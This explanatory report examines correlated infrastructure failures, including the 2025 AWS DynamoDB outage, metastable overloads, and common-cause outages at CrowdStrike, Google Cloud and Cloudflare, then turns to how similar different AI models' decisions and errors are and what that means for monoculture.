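| 5:38 a.m. | Engineers finish switching off DynamoDB's address automation worldwide |
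| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic removal of "unhealthy" capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network updates return to normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Launches are fully back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends for most services |

### How the address disappeared

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name, such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com, into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect. DynamoDB's name leads to hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Their capacity changes constantly, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

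One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, all doing the same work, so that updates continue if one fails. Before changing a record, an Enactor must obtain a lock that stops the other two from changing it at the same time. If the lock is taken, the Enactor waits and tries again.

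Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained what went wrong in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With two of the Enactors labelled A and B, and with plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use, which it is.
2. A fails to get a lock several times in a row and falls far behind.
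3. The Planner keeps writing new plans, and Enactor B applies plan 145 everywhere.
4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145.
5. A finally gets the lock and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It does not repeat its check, which is now badly out of date.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110. This is now the plan in use, so DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address.

This kind of fault is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of several processes acts first. An old plan alone would have done little harm, because the next update would have replaced it. The next update should have replaced the empty record too. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that engineers could restore it. Both changes were part of a single transaction, so if one failed, the other did too. With no plan in use, the pointer had nothing to refer to. The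 software could not handle this, and every update by every Enactor failed.

*AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, lists five features that combined to cause the failure: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the rollback pointer. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable or easier to understand. After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct. Later changes had introduced the race condition, so a more careful review of the original design would not have helped.

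The repair was slow partly because many other systems were also raising alarms. Howard said his team alone received hundreds. One pointed directly at the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it among the others. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the Enactors, the part that had broken.

Much of AWS kept working. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But some dependencies crossed regions. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because the system that checks accounts was returning wrong answers, and the centre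 had been designed to handle that system not responding.

### Why fixing the address did not end the outage

A physical server at AWS needs a current lease from a management system to accept a new virtual machine, and the management system has to confirm that lease every few minutes. Those confirmations depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to renew so many leases across the region that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

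AWS called the result congestive collapse, a state in which a system is fully busy but completes almost no useful work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 servers request a lease at the same moment, the management system handles 500 requests a second in order of arrival, and each request expires after 120 seconds. Working through the queue takes 200 seconds. The first 60,000 servers get their leases in time. The other 40,000 requests expire, and those servers send new requests, which go to the back of the queue.

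This backlog would still clear if expired requests stayed in the queue. The system would waste time on them, but every server would have a lease after 320 seconds. But if 60,000 expired requests from the outage are already at the front of the queue, working through them takes 120 seconds, by which time all 100,000 new requests have expired too.

| Time | Expired requests in queue | Live requests behind them | Leases granted so far |
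|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 140,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 6 minutes | 180,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

*Illustrative figures, not data from AWS.*

The system works at full speed throughout but grants no leases. Every two minutes, the servers send 100,000 requests and the system handles 60,000, all of which have already expired. Because no server gets a lease, they all keep sending requests.

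Emptying the queue removes the expired requests, and throttling, or limiting new requests, stops them from building up again. If the system admits 50,000 servers at a time, each batch takes 100 seconds, nothing expires, and all 100,000 servers have leases after 200 seconds. The system works at the same speed as before but no longer spends time on expired requests. Throttling alone would be slower, because if engineers blocked all new requests at the six-minute mark without emptying the queue, the system would first spend more than nine minutes on requests that nobody was waiting for.

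AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other steps before they throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting the management machines. The restarts cleared the machines' queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

The delayed work then overloaded the next system, Network Manager, which sends out the network settings a new virtual machine needs before it can communicate. Hours of these updates had accumulated. From 6:21 a.m. AWS could launch machines, but many had no working connection until much later.

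This in turn made health checks unreliable on AWS's Network Load Balancers, which test each machine and stop sending traffic to any that fail. The balancers brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed one check and passed the next, and the checking system kept removing them and putting them back. This overloaded the checking system and delayed its tests, and the delays triggered an automatic response that took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of service. That left some customers with too little capacity for their traffic.

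Other automation made the shortage worse. When health checks failed, it shut down machines that ran Lambda, AWS's service for short programs, while AWS was still struggling to launch replacements. Redshift also tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and some of its customers had no service until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. Replacing suspect machines is sensible as long as new ones are available.

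Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic removal of capacity, which brought all the healthy machines back into service. They switched automatic removal on again at 2:09 p.m. They had already turned off the Planner and Enactors in every region, because the same race could have happened in any of them. Without them, DynamoDB's addresses stayed as they were. AWS could operate this way for several days because it adds capacity to DynamoDB weeks or months in advance.

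### Overloads that outlast their trigger

The lease backlog was a metastable failure, an overload that persists after its trigger has gone because the system's response keeps it overloaded. Repairing DynamoDB removed the trigger, but the leases stayed stuck for another three hours. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for such failures, based on cases at Facebook.

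Their framework divides a system's normal condition into two states. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from any temporary overload. In a vulnerable state, the system handles its normal load well, but a large enough trigger can start a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded. Operators often choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is much cheaper.

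*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handling 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers arrive too late to use, so they never refill the cache, and the overload continues.

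The most common kind of metastable failure is a retry storm, in which clients resend requests that have timed out and so cause more delays. In an example from the slides by Huang and colleagues, a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A temporary problem cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, clients resend them, and the load doubles to 1,400. The server remains overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

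Huang and colleagues proved that a system is safe from this kind of failure if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which its own reactions, such as retries, can multiply the work. If clients send each request at most twice, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second is safe below 500. This means leaving more than half of its capacity idle in normal operation. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe.

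A system can be vulnerable even when it normally runs well below capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The load was raised to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to five. With a queue that could hold 150 requests, the server still had not recovered half an hour later, but it did recover when the queue could hold only 35.

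The results differ because a server handling ten requests a second takes 15 seconds to clear a full queue of 150, and clients wait only 5 seconds. It clears a full queue of 35 in 3.5 seconds. Engineers often allow long queues to avoid turning requests away, but here the long queue meant that the server handled requests after clients had stopped waiting.

Once a system is stuck, engineers have to decide how much load to remove. Huang and colleagues found that this is hard to judge without understanding the feedback loop, and that this difficulty makes outages longer. Models can help engineers decide. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) studied a similar server that normally received 9.5 requests a second. Ten minutes after a spike, the server was still stuck at its normal load, but it recovered quickly when they limited the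 load to eight requests a second.

### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They also described one at Twitter from inside the company, bringing the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers directly reduced the load in more than half. Hidden bugs and engineers' mistakes accounted for about 45% of the triggers. Metastable failures also caused at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade.

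The study shows that these failures make up a substantial share of the worst outages, but not how often an overload turns into one, because public reports rarely cover recoveries. In one of the mildest cases, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity did recover from a severe trigger and a large increase in work once the trigger was gone. Many of the reports were also vague, and the researchers marked some of their cases as only plausible. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that timeouts, retries, health checks and similar measures prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures. They give no figures, but a large cloud would be hard to run if this were not true.

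DynamoDB had already suffered a metastable failure in September 2015, which the 2022 study includes. Its storage servers regularly requested their data assignments from a central service, and stopped serving customers if the response took too long. The responses had grown much larger as customers adopted a new feature, and some now took nearly the maximum allowed time to prepare. At 2:19 a.m. on 20 September, a brief network fault made many servers send requests at once. The central service slowed down, servers timed out and retried, and servers unaffected by the fault began to time out too. Within 18 minutes, about 55% of customers' requests were failing, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*.

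Engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too overloaded to process their commands. At 5:06 a.m. they paused requests to it, which let them add the capacity, and most customers had service again by 7:10. Among other changes, AWS expanded the central service, reduced how often servers sent it requests and allowed more time for a response. The address fault in the 2025 outage was new, but servers again lost their standing because they could not renew it in time, and engineers again had to hold back requests before the system could recover.

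### When the parts are all trying to help

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the usual focus on overload is too narrow. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, they trace these failures to parts that disturb one another as each tries to restore order. Reducing the load can end a retry storm, but in their analysis, changing which work comes first is often better. For example, a server could answer original requests before retries, or clients could wait longer before each new attempt.

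One of their cases, from a large gaming platform, closely resembles the problem with AWS's health checks. A management program kept a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending regular signals, the program put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the rest were so overloaded that they failed to send their signals, so the program put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep almost instantly but took much longer to wake. By the time the replacements were ready, too few other servers were active to share the load, so the replacements also failed to send their signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

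The researchers solved this by delaying each sleep command until replacements were running. The delay had to be longer than the time a server took to wake plus the time the program waited for a missing signal. They proved that the system would then recover once the crashes stopped, assuming that servers return to normal as soon as enough of them are active. The program did not need to identify why a server had stopped sending signals. The drawback is that a server that really is faulty stays in service for longer.

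### Amazon's remedies

AWS fixed the race condition within two days and had DynamoDB's address automation running again in every region by 28 October. It also intended to add safeguards against incorrect plans, further test how leases recover, and limit the work entering its network-update systems based on the length of the queue. The queue-based limit deals with congestive collapse most directly, because it cuts off new work before requests start to expire.

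AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can automatically remove when health checks fail. The limit keeps most of the healthy machines in service while engineers investigate if the checks are wrong, but it also means the balancer keeps sending some customers to broken machines if the checks are right. The best limit therefore depends on how often the checks are wrong, and in October they were wrong at many balancers for the same reason. A limit on each balancer caps the damage to its customers, but all the balancers could still remove their permitted share at the same time.

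AWS also wants to divide DynamoDB into independent units, called cells, each with its own address and address automation. A repeat of the October fault would then affect only one cell. Dulac and colleagues recommend this kind of decoupling. The change depends on customers updating their software, which Howard repeatedly asked the audience to do.

AWS could also send routine changes through a slow, cautious process and keep a fast one for emergencies. Most of the Planner's plans were for changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited for hours, and the race would not have surfaced if there had been fewer plans. But engineers would use the fast process so rarely that they could not be sure it would work when they needed it. Howard presented this as an open choice.

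None of these changes would necessarily prevent a metastable failure that starts somewhere else. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model, such a failure always requires a feedback loop, so engineers can look for such loops. But a large cloud has a great many loops, and many are harmless. As of May 2025, Isaacs and colleagues had simulated up to three services that depended on one another. The October failure passed through at least four: DynamoDB, the lease system, Network Manager and the load balancers' health checks.

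## One faulty update sent everywhere: outages from shared software

The AWS outage was a cascade, in which each overloaded system disrupted the next. Machines can also fail together without affecting one another, if they all load the same faulty file. This is a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail from a single source.

Spare machines give little protection against failures with a common cause. Suppose a service needs only one of its three servers, and each server is down 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, all three are down together a millionth of the time. If a tenth of each server's downtime comes from a faulty file that all three load, they are down together about a thousandth of the time, which is a thousand times as long.

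The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. If a bad file crashes a million machines and none of them affects another, R is 0 despite the size of the outage. Loosening the links between machines would do nothing in this case, but sending the file to a few machines first would help enormously.

### CrowdStrike: the missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updates it. New versions of the program go through long testing and a Windows certification scheme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends "channel files", which contain patterns of suspicious behaviour for the program to look for.

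In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program mistakenly supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there, so they could not reveal the mistake.

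On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The company's checking software passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st value and read an invalid part of memory. An error like this usually crashes only the program that makes it, but this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

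The crashes began at 04:09 UTC, according to a company statement in Intelligent Tech Channels, and hit millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but because Falcon loads early when a computer starts, some machines kept crashing before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers manual steps for these machines. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its earlier level, within the usual weekly variation.

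This was almost purely a common-cause failure. One machine's crash did not cause another's, and cascades began only where other services depended on a crashed machine.

### Google Cloud: blank fields in every region

Google Cloud checks each request from a customer's software against permissions and usage limits. A program called Service Control does this separately in each region, which should keep a fault in one region from spreading to others. But it reads its rules from regional databases that all receive the same policies.

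Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's report on the outage. On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control that could not handle a policy with blank fields. Engineers released it one region at a time as a precaution, but no policy yet used the new code, so the fault stayed hidden. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed worldwide and crashed again each time it restarted.

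Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built in a switch to turn off the new code, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. The smaller regions then began to recover.

In some of the larger regions, the common-cause failure became a cascade. Many copies of Service Control restarted at once to recover, and their requests overloaded the database they all needed, as retries do in a retry storm. The region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, while engineers limited the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases.

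Failures also spread to other companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cloudflare lost several services that depended on Google Cloud and that Ventrata had trouble with online orders and payments. Google's status page was down too, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

A shared component can take down different AI models in the same way. On 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted a safety filter used by all of Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud (2026), error rates rose across all the Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform for nearly two hours. A customer who kept a second Gemini model as a backup would have gained little. (Model monoculture, where many agents rely on the same model, is a separate weakness.)

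### Cloudflare: a fault that came and went

Cloudflare scores each request to its customers' websites to estimate whether a person or a program sent it. The scoring model needs a list of traits to examine, called a feature file. In November 2025 Cloudflare was rebuilding this file every five minutes and sending it to every machine in its network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed some database permissions. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name, without specifying which database it meant. With the new permissions, it also found columns in a second database and filled the file with duplicates. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the scoring software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200, which let it reserve memory in advance. The faulty file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.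 (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but 60 traits would have to more than triple to pass 200.)

The errors stopped and started, which confused the engineers. They were making the permission change one part of the database at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already changed. If they had changed a quarter of the database, for example, about one file in four would have been bad. Each file went to the whole network, so every five minutes the network might recover or fail again.

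Internal faults rarely behave like that, so the team suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, went down at the same time by coincidence. Eventually every part of the database was producing bad files, and the errors became constant. Engineers stopped the files at 14:24 and installed an older one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

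Some machines ran older software that did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

The bad file was the common cause, but failures spread from it in several ways. Cloudflare's data store and its login service for companies both failed because they relied on the crashed software. Debugging tools automatically added detail to each error, which used so much processing power that responses slowed. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded Cloudflare's control panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

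### Three ways to limit the damage

In all three incidents, engineers had been more careful with code than with data. CrowdStrike certified new versions of its program, but only with the channel files that existed at the time. Google released its code region by region but its policies everywhere at once. Cloudflare introduced its database change gradually, but any changed part of the database could produce a file for the entire network.

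In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and then sends it to larger groups. If an update would crash every one of a million machines, sending it to 1% of them first limits the damage to 10,000. CrowdStrike adopted this method for channel files after July 2024 and gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

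The method works only if the fault appears during the wait. Google's code was in place for two weeks without any sign of trouble. Google therefore promised to put new code behind "feature flags", switches that activate it for a few internal projects before anyone else. With flags, the blank policy would still have gone everywhere, but it would have crashed Service Control only where the new code was active. Google also said it would copy data between regions in steps.

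Falling back to the last good file limits the damage from faults that still get through. A program checks each new file before using it and keeps the old one if the new one is unreadable or too large. With this safeguard, Cloudflare's software would have scored requests using a slightly outdated feature file. The safeguard does not help when a file passes the checks but contains wrong information.

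Randomising retry times prevents the kind of surge that hit Google's database. Suppose 10,000 programs restart together and the database can handle 500 requests a second. If they all wait exactly one second before retrying, then two, then four, their requests arrive together every time. But if each program retries at a random moment within the waiting period, the requests spread out. Once the period reaches 32 seconds, the database receives about 313 requests a second on average, even if every earlier attempt has failed. Google acknowledged that Service Control had lacked this feature, known as randomised exponential backoff.

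### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" programme

Cloudflare had a second global outage on 5 December 2025, again after a configuration change that took effect everywhere at once. The company then started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it completed in spring 2026.

The main change was a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and automatically reverses any that cause trouble. Cloudflare explains that teams could already release configuration in stages, but each had to do a lot of work to set this up, and many didn't. Snapstone makes staged release the default for products that handle customers' traffic.

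When a new file is bad, Cloudflare's software now also keeps the last good version where it can. For cases where there isn't one, engineers have decided in advance whether each product should "fail open", letting traffic through without the usual check, or "fail close", blocking it. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection, since letting some unwanted bots reach a website is better than making the website unavailable. A login check might need to fail close instead.

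Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' own programs, has one copy only for free customers, who receive updates first. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers this way in one week. This protects paying customers partly by testing updates on free customers.

During the outages, engineers also struggled with tools that depended on the network they were trying to repair. Cloudflare created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026. AI reviewers now check all code against company rules, including one that bans the programming shortcut that caused the November crash.

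Cloudflare says the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment, and the real test will be a fault nobody planned for. Snapstone is also a new shared dependency, so if it breaks, many teams could lose their normal way of releasing changes, including fixes.

### The case for speed

A company that delays a security update for a day may leave its customers exposed for that day. CrowdStrike created channel files to respond to new kinds of attack without waiting for a new version of Falcon. Cloudflare sent out its feature file every few minutes because operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly. According to Plushcap, the December outage began with a change meant to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

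But staging can take much less than a day. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November fault at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, and Google's engineers were responding within two minutes. Crashes are easy to notice, so a ten-minute pause after the first small group would probably have been enough to stop either file. Cloudflare rebuilt its file every five minutes, so the pause would have meant running about two versions behind.

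Faults that don't cause crashes need a longer wait to detect. If an update makes a security program miss certain attacks, for example, the mistake might take days to show up. The argument for speed is therefore strongest when attackers are already using a flaw, and weak for routine updates, which could wait with little harm.

### The outages of November 2026

Large US organisations suffered a string of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026, and many people suspected a single cause. The explanations below are the organisations' own, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

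| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer, plus heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
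| 16 November | United Airlines departures | A technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. They had some interest in reassuring people, and the explanations from United and Marriott are too vague to rule out much. Still, nobody has identified a shared file, supplier or component behind the outages, or shown that one set off another.

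The timing is weak evidence of a link. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. Walker writes that the number of outages that week was also the highest in 12 months. But there were only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

Chance alone can put several major outages into one week. If major outages happen independently at an average of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more. So even if all three fell in the same week, that kind of coincidence would happen several times a year. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Walker that people tend to see patterns whether or not they exist.

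Hurried repairs may have made several of the outages more likely without linking them directly. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations are racing to fix them before attackers exploit them. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having to release fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as before. Companies also used to install these fixes at weekends, when fewer people would notice a mistake, but now often install them midweek. The pressure to hurry works like the storm in the power-line records, which raised the chance of failure for every line at once.

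Only the NSA outage has a clear official connection to this pressure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff fixed flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its outage, and the fix involved dated from the summer, although the company did not say what the fix was for. At the FAA, the suspicion fell on new equipment: a router in Barmann's account, and a fibre-optic cable according to Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*

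At least two of the outages did involve a cascade within one organisation. At Microsoft, servers became overloaded during recovery. At the FAA, the flood of traffic spread the problem to older equipment.

Security experts quoted in Political Wire's *How AI Is Driving Mass Tech Outages* (2026) expect mass outages to become standard as AI exposes more flaws, but a single bad week isn't enough to confirm that. If hurried patching is making systems less reliable, major outages should stay well above five a month for some time, and more of them should begin with a security fix.

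## How alike the decisions of different AI models are

AI agents that run on the same model, or on very similar ones, share the source of their decisions, which is more basic than sharing a faulty file. Using models from several companies, the obvious remedy for this model monoculture, helps only if those models produce different decisions.

### Why a small correlation matters

Suppose 10,000 agents each buy or sell one share, with an even chance of either. If they decide independently, the purchases and sales nearly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 100 shares.

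Correlation measures how closely two agents' decisions move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For N agents whose individual decisions have a spread (standard deviation) of s, and a correlation of c between each pair, the spread of the total is:

s × √(N + N(N − 1)c)

The first term, N, comes from each agent's own variation, and the second, N(N − 1)c, comes from the correlation between pairs of agents. With 10,000 agents, N(N − 1) is almost 100 million, so the second term is larger than the first once c exceeds about 0.0001.

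| Correlation | Spread of the total | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100s | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1,005s | 99 |
| 0.1 | about 3,164s | 10 |

The last column, N divided by 1 + (N − 1)c, gives the number of independent agents whose average decision would vary as much as that of N agents with correlation c. When c is 0.1, this number stays below 10 however many agents there are.

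Someone watching only two agents would need about 40,000 decisions from each to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

The spread is also a poor guide to the imbalance on the worst day. If the agents act independently on 99 days in 100 and all make the same trade on the remaining day, the correlation is again 0.01 and the spread about 1,005 shares, but the imbalance on that day is 10,000 shares.

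In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a milder version of this pattern. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlation between every pair of models had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases the true rate is uncertain, but even the low end of its estimated range, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

### Shared answers and shared errors

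Two models often agree because both are right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81%. Researchers therefore look mainly at mistakes to judge how alike two models are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers would seem plausible to almost anyone. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when the models came from different companies.

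Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could have. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity was higher among the more accurate models.

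Some models from 2026 show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. By the formula above, the three leading models together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies were about as alike as leading models from the same company.

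Mistakes in the answer key could produce much of that correlation. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong and the models made independent errors on 3% of questions, the models would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the result for their open models, but the result would be much more sensitive to wrong labels for highly accurate models. A few wrong labels could not explain the correlation of 0.60 on a second test, about safety, where the three models matched the key only 71% of the time. But the models may have applied a shared standard of safety that differed from the labellers' standard.

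More capable models seem to be more alike on many tests, but not on all of them. Weak models can also be very alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions, and mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between its two best performers, Claude and Gemini, over 62 tasks, while a weaker group averaged 0.90.

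The reason models become alike is also unclear. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes much of the similarity to training on the answers people prefer, which raised correlations by 0.24 to 0.28 in one set of comparisons. When Hossain and colleagues tried another kind of training on three small models, correlation fell slightly.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. Agents that reach the same correct answer can also cause trouble when they compete for something scarce. For example, if every agent finds the cheapest flight, they all try to book the same seats.

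### Questions with no right answer

Many of an agent's choices, such as how to word a message, have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar their responses were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

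The responses in the random pairs were mostly to different requests, so they were bound to differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses to the same request typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Most of the apparent similarity could therefore come from answering the same request. Some of the effect remained, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

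Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the responses compared it to a river. People might well do the same, but neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Asking for originality made the most common idea less dominant, so differences in users' instructions can produce some variety.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

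Monoculture can do harm even if the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued this on theoretical grounds in 2021, using hiring as their example.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two firms each hire one person from three applicants, two of whom are suitable. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's staff judge independently of the other's, and rank the unsuitable applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. An algorithm is more accurate, ranking that applicant first 10% of the time, second 44% and last 46%.

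| | Firm A hires the unsuitable applicant | Firm B hires the unsuitable applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on their staff | 26% | 26% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 18% | 28% |
| Both use the algorithm | 27% | 27% |

Each firm is better off switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both switch, both do slightly worse than before. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the unsuitable applicant second, the firm that chooses second hires that person, because the other firm has already taken the top-ranked applicant. With a separate ranking, the second firm might have avoided the mistake. A much more accurate algorithm would have helped both firms even if both used it.

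Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate twenty firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from.

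### Trading experiments

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the crowd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), a Federal Reserve study first published in 2025, used four language models to repeat an experiment previously run on 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value, which was right 70% of the time, and could see previous trades. In a version where herding could be profitable, the professionals fully followed their own signals in 51% of decisions and herded in about 6%. The models followed theirs in 97% of decisions and never herded.

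Ignoring the crowd was sometimes a mistake, because earlier trades contained useful information. The models herded in 47% of cases when the researchers gave them extra guidance on making the best decision. The models were also sensitive to presentation. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51% when red meant good news and green meant bad.

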